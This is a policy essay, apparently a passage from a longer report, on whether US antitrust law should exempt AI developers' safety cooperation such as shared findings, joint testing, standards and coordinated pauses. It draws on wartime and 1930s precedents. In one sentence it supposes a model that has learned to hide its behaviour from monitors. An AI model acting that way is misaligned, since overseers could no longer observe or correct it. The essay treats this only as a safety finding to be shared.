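Supervision would be much weaker than under section 708. Companies would not need approval or have to wait after giving notice. No official would have to attend their meetings, nobody would have to keep a transcript, and the agreement would have no expiry date. The government would also have to keep the notice secret. In the Socony-Vacuum case, the oil companies lost partly because they had told officials about their buying programme but had not obtained approval. Under this bill, telling officials in advance would be enough, if the companies could later prove their purpose.

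### What the arguments take from history

The bill's supporters rely mainly on the cybersecurity law of 2015. Just Security published the fullest case for this precedent, written by people whose organisation had advised the sponsors. They think AI companies now need the same legal certainty that the law gave companies sharing information about cyberattacks. They quote Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. He testified that members had been cautious in discussing how to detect distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of someone else's model, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

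This is good evidence that legal uncertainty discourages some useful conversations. But the 2015 law protects the sharing of information and related help, and it provides no example of competitors agreeing to delay their products. The article also has no figures on whether companies shared more after the law passed. Its authors acknowledge that personal rivalries and commercial pressure may also keep AI companies from cooperating.

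Felstead wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop it becoming "cover for ordinary collusion". He suggests, among other things, amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which now excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions that demonstrably reduced a specific risk, through a process that was public, temporary and open to review. He notes that the Act's original supporters thought the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and he infers that a similar threat now holds back safety work. That inference is reasonable for joint research but weaker for a pause, because Congress deliberately left output restrictions out of the Act.

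Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, prefers standard-setting bodies, in which companies and sometimes governments agree on technical requirements. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), from his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, argues that profit-seeking competitors cannot be trusted to choose the right amount of innovation and would almost certainly choose too little. But the members of a standards body could agree not to deploy a product the body found unsafe, and insurers could refuse to cover one.

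Hovenkamp supports this with court decisions. He writes that the Supreme Court first approved standard-setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring, although that ruling mainly concerned the exchange of statistics on costs and past sales. A later case about commercial refrigerators supports his argument better. In it, an appeals court upheld a sanitation body's construction standards and ruled that a manufacturer challenging them had to show discrimination or plainly unreasonable conduct.

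He also describes how companies have abused standards. Makers of steel electrical conduit, the tubing that protects wires, organised a bloc within the National Fire Protection Association to vote against plastic conduit regardless of its merits. The association reversed its decision under threat of an antitrust case, and builders now use plastic conduit widely. In another case, competitors used false statements to persuade an engineering society to reject a rival's valve.

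In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published seven anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Most of the experts rejected a statutory exemption, though several wanted guidance from the agencies or a clearance letter. Three appealed to history, but none named a case. One said American law had long disfavoured exemptions, another said industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and the third said a single exemption written by Congress was unlikely to work well. The steel conduit case supports the claim about safety standards. The claim that American law has disfavoured exemptions is only partly right, because Congress granted them in 1933, 1942, 1950, 1975 and 2015, usually with conditions.

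Presidents often helped to settle the conflicts between national security and antitrust law in O'Keefe's case studies, which suggests that the companies' prospects depend heavily on the White House. In the Second World War, the military protected companies from prosecution because it wanted more weapons, whereas a pause would reduce output, at least for a while. Hovenkamp reports that Trump opposes restraints on AI because he fears losing ground to China, so national security could now be an argument for enforcing the antitrust laws. Even a friendly president could not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

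*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" but offers its own way to structure safety talks. Ferguson is similarly suspicious. The steel code of 1933 is an example of what he fears, because it gave existing producers an antitrust exemption and also barred anyone from building new furnaces.

It would be hard to prove what the AI companies really want, and the danger of a cartel would remain even if they were sincere. The cotton manufacturers' code banned child labour and also limited how many hours mills could run their machines. The same agreement can benefit the public and restrain competition, so officials would have to judge each restriction separately.

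### Matching AI proposals with precedents

The four main proposals for "safety cooperation" have quite different precedents, though the companies and their critics often discuss them as if they were one activity. Felstead (2025) covers joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources, as well as restrictions on output.

| Proposal | Nearest precedent | What is similar | What is different |
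|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Wartime exchange of penicillin research | Companies can share some knowledge without revealing how they make the product | A finding about an unreleased AI model may reveal a company's plans |
| Joint testing | The Army's committees of carbine makers | Competitors work on common inspection methods | The Army was the only buyer and knew what it wanted |
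| Common standards | Bodies that set electrical and building standards | Industry experts write requirements before products go on sale | Engineers know much more about how wiring fails than about how advanced AI fails |
| Coordinated pause | Cuts in American car production in 1941 | Competitors reduce output for a public purpose, although each would lose by doing so alone | Officials could count cars, and the factories had war work to turn to |

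**Sharing findings** has the closest precedent. Penicillin companies reported to a government committee, which passed on the companies' results with their consent. An AI developer could similarly report that a model had learned to hide its behaviour from monitors, without explaining how it trained the model. Newcomers may benefit less from such sharing. In the wartime rubber programme, they knew too little about their rivals' work to ask for the right data. The Frontier Model Forum's members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not SpaceXAI or smaller developers.

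**Joint testing** has already happened without an antitrust exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already available to the public. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may explain that limit. Testing is most useful before release, when a company can still fix a problem, but a competitor who tests a model then gets an early look at the product. An outside tester could avoid this by reporting only to the developer and the government. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

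**Common standards** are fairly safe in law, but the conduit case shows how they can exclude competitors. An AI standard could exclude developers who publish their models as open weights, which anyone can download, alter and run. These developers cannot monitor users or block misuse, but a company that keeps its model closed, on its own computers, can. A standard that required such monitoring might prevent real harm, but it would also remove the closed models' cheapest competitors. If the companies with closed models had most of the votes, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they had backed the standard to prevent harm or to exclude competitors.

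Standards bodies can also be slow. Hovenkamp prefers them partly because legislation responds slowly, but the fire association publishes a new edition of its electrical code only every three years. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months.

**A coordinated pause** has the weakest historical match. Officials requested the 1941 cuts in car production, whereas the Senate bill would let AI developers design a pause themselves and then inform the government. The 1941 episode is therefore better evidence for a pause directed by the government than for one run by companies.

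### Is a pause a production quota?

A pause's stated aim, unlike a cartel's, is to protect people who may never have used the product. This difference matters economically because competition can produce too much of something that harms outsiders.

The five chemical firms from the earlier example show why. Their agreement to sell 100 fewer tonnes a week gained them $600 and cost their customers $900. Suppose the chemical also pollutes a river, and neither the firms nor their customers pay for the damage.

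| Damage per tonne | Damage the cut prevents | Firms' gain | Customers' loss | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $600 | $900 | $300 loss |
| $1 | $100 | $600 | $900 | $200 loss |
| $5 | $500 | $600 | $900 | $200 gain |

The same cut can therefore be harmful or beneficial. The firms gain $600 in every row, so their enthusiasm for the agreement is no guide to the damage, and someone else has to measure it. That is much harder for AI than for a polluted river, because the worst predicted harms from AI have not happened and experts disagree about how likely they are.

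A pause in development also differs from an ordinary quota because companies could keep selling their existing models. Customers would lose the better models they might have had, which is the loss the subscribers claim. The developers would save the cost of training new models and face less pressure from one another, but would give up the income from those models. A pause might raise or lower their profits, depending on how long it lasted and what happened to prices. The leading company would benefit most from an agreement that stopped its rivals from catching up.

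The effect of a pause also depends on which research it stops. Hovenkamp cites a 1969 case in which the government accused carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so the court did not decide whether they had done it. Such an agreement would have harmed people who breathed the exhaust as well as people who bought cars. A pause that stopped companies from training more powerful models might protect outsiders, but it could harm them if it also stopped companies from competing to make models safer.

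These distinctions matter little in law, and a safety defence would probably fail after the 1978 ruling against the engineers. Felstead thinks a judge might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell mostly on people outside the market. Hovenkamp also allows that a powerful enough threat might change the courts' attitude, but neither of them expects companies to rely on this.

### Who would know if a company cheated?

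The most detailed proposal for a pause, as Felstead describes it, comes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop working on it and notify the others, which would stop work on similar models. They would resume once they had dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

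In the weakest version of this scheme, each company would decide for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. That would carry little antitrust risk but would probably achieve little. In the strongest version, the companies would sign a formal agreement. In a third version, each would make a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and call the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still limit what its competitors could do. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

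Anthropic says each company would have to verify that the others had stopped training. The temptation to cheat could be large, since a developer that secretly kept training might come out of the pause well ahead. The industrial codes of the 1930s collapsed when companies saw that violators went unpunished, even though rivals could discover a price cut fairly easily. Training inside a company's own data centre would be harder to detect.

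An auditor could solve part of this problem by inspecting each company separately and telling the others only whether it had complied. The pencil makers' code similarly collected production figures under secret names. But an auditor paid by the companies would have a reason to please them, and one without access to their computers would have to trust what they reported.

### Companies outside the agreement

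A pause among a few American companies would leave other developers free to continue. The codes of the 1930s dealt with outsiders by binding every firm in the industry and allowing limits on competing imports. An antitrust exemption cannot do either, because it only permits companies to cooperate.

Foreign developers are the harder problem. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, but that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. If a foreign competitor kept improving at the same rate, a six-month pause could erase that lead. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up, and it wants any pause to include developers in several countries.

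This estimate may exaggerate the downside of a pause. If foreign developers rely on distilling American models, a pause would slow them too, because they would have no new models to copy. An article in Just Security uses this argument to support a coordinated limit on early access to new models. It notes that one company's restraint would achieve little if foreign developers could copy a similar model from its competitor. How far the argument applies to a full pause depends on how much foreign developers can achieve on their own.

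The American exemptions offer little help in getting other countries to agree to an international pause. In 1971 the US government let oil companies bargain together, but it could not make Libya or Iran accept a joint settlement. The International Energy Agency is a closer precedent because governments accepted obligations to one another and American companies then worked within that system. During the 1979 shortage, however, members promised to reduce demand but faced no penalty for failing, and many rushed to build up their stocks.

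### Whether officials could supervise a pause

Someone would have to decide when to begin a pause and when it was safe to end it. Anthropic acknowledges that no institution yet has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or release. A recent executive order called for a voluntary government review in the 30 days before a new frontier model comes out. Officials could gain useful experience from such reviews, but a review just before release comes too late for them to supervise the model's training.

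The Senate bill would send companies' notices to antitrust lawyers, who can recognise a cartel. But to stop a delay on safety grounds, the Attorney General would have to show that the delay was likely to increase AI risks. One of the Chamber's experts thought weighing competition against safety was beyond the antitrust agencies' "remit and expertise", and another had little confidence in today's agencies.

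Officials in the National Recovery Administration and the wartime rubber programme also depended heavily on the companies they supervised. The government could hire its own AI specialists or ask outside researchers to check the companies' claims, but either group would need to work quickly. The medical supply agreement of 2020 took 143 days to prepare. At the rate METR found, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would more than double in that time.
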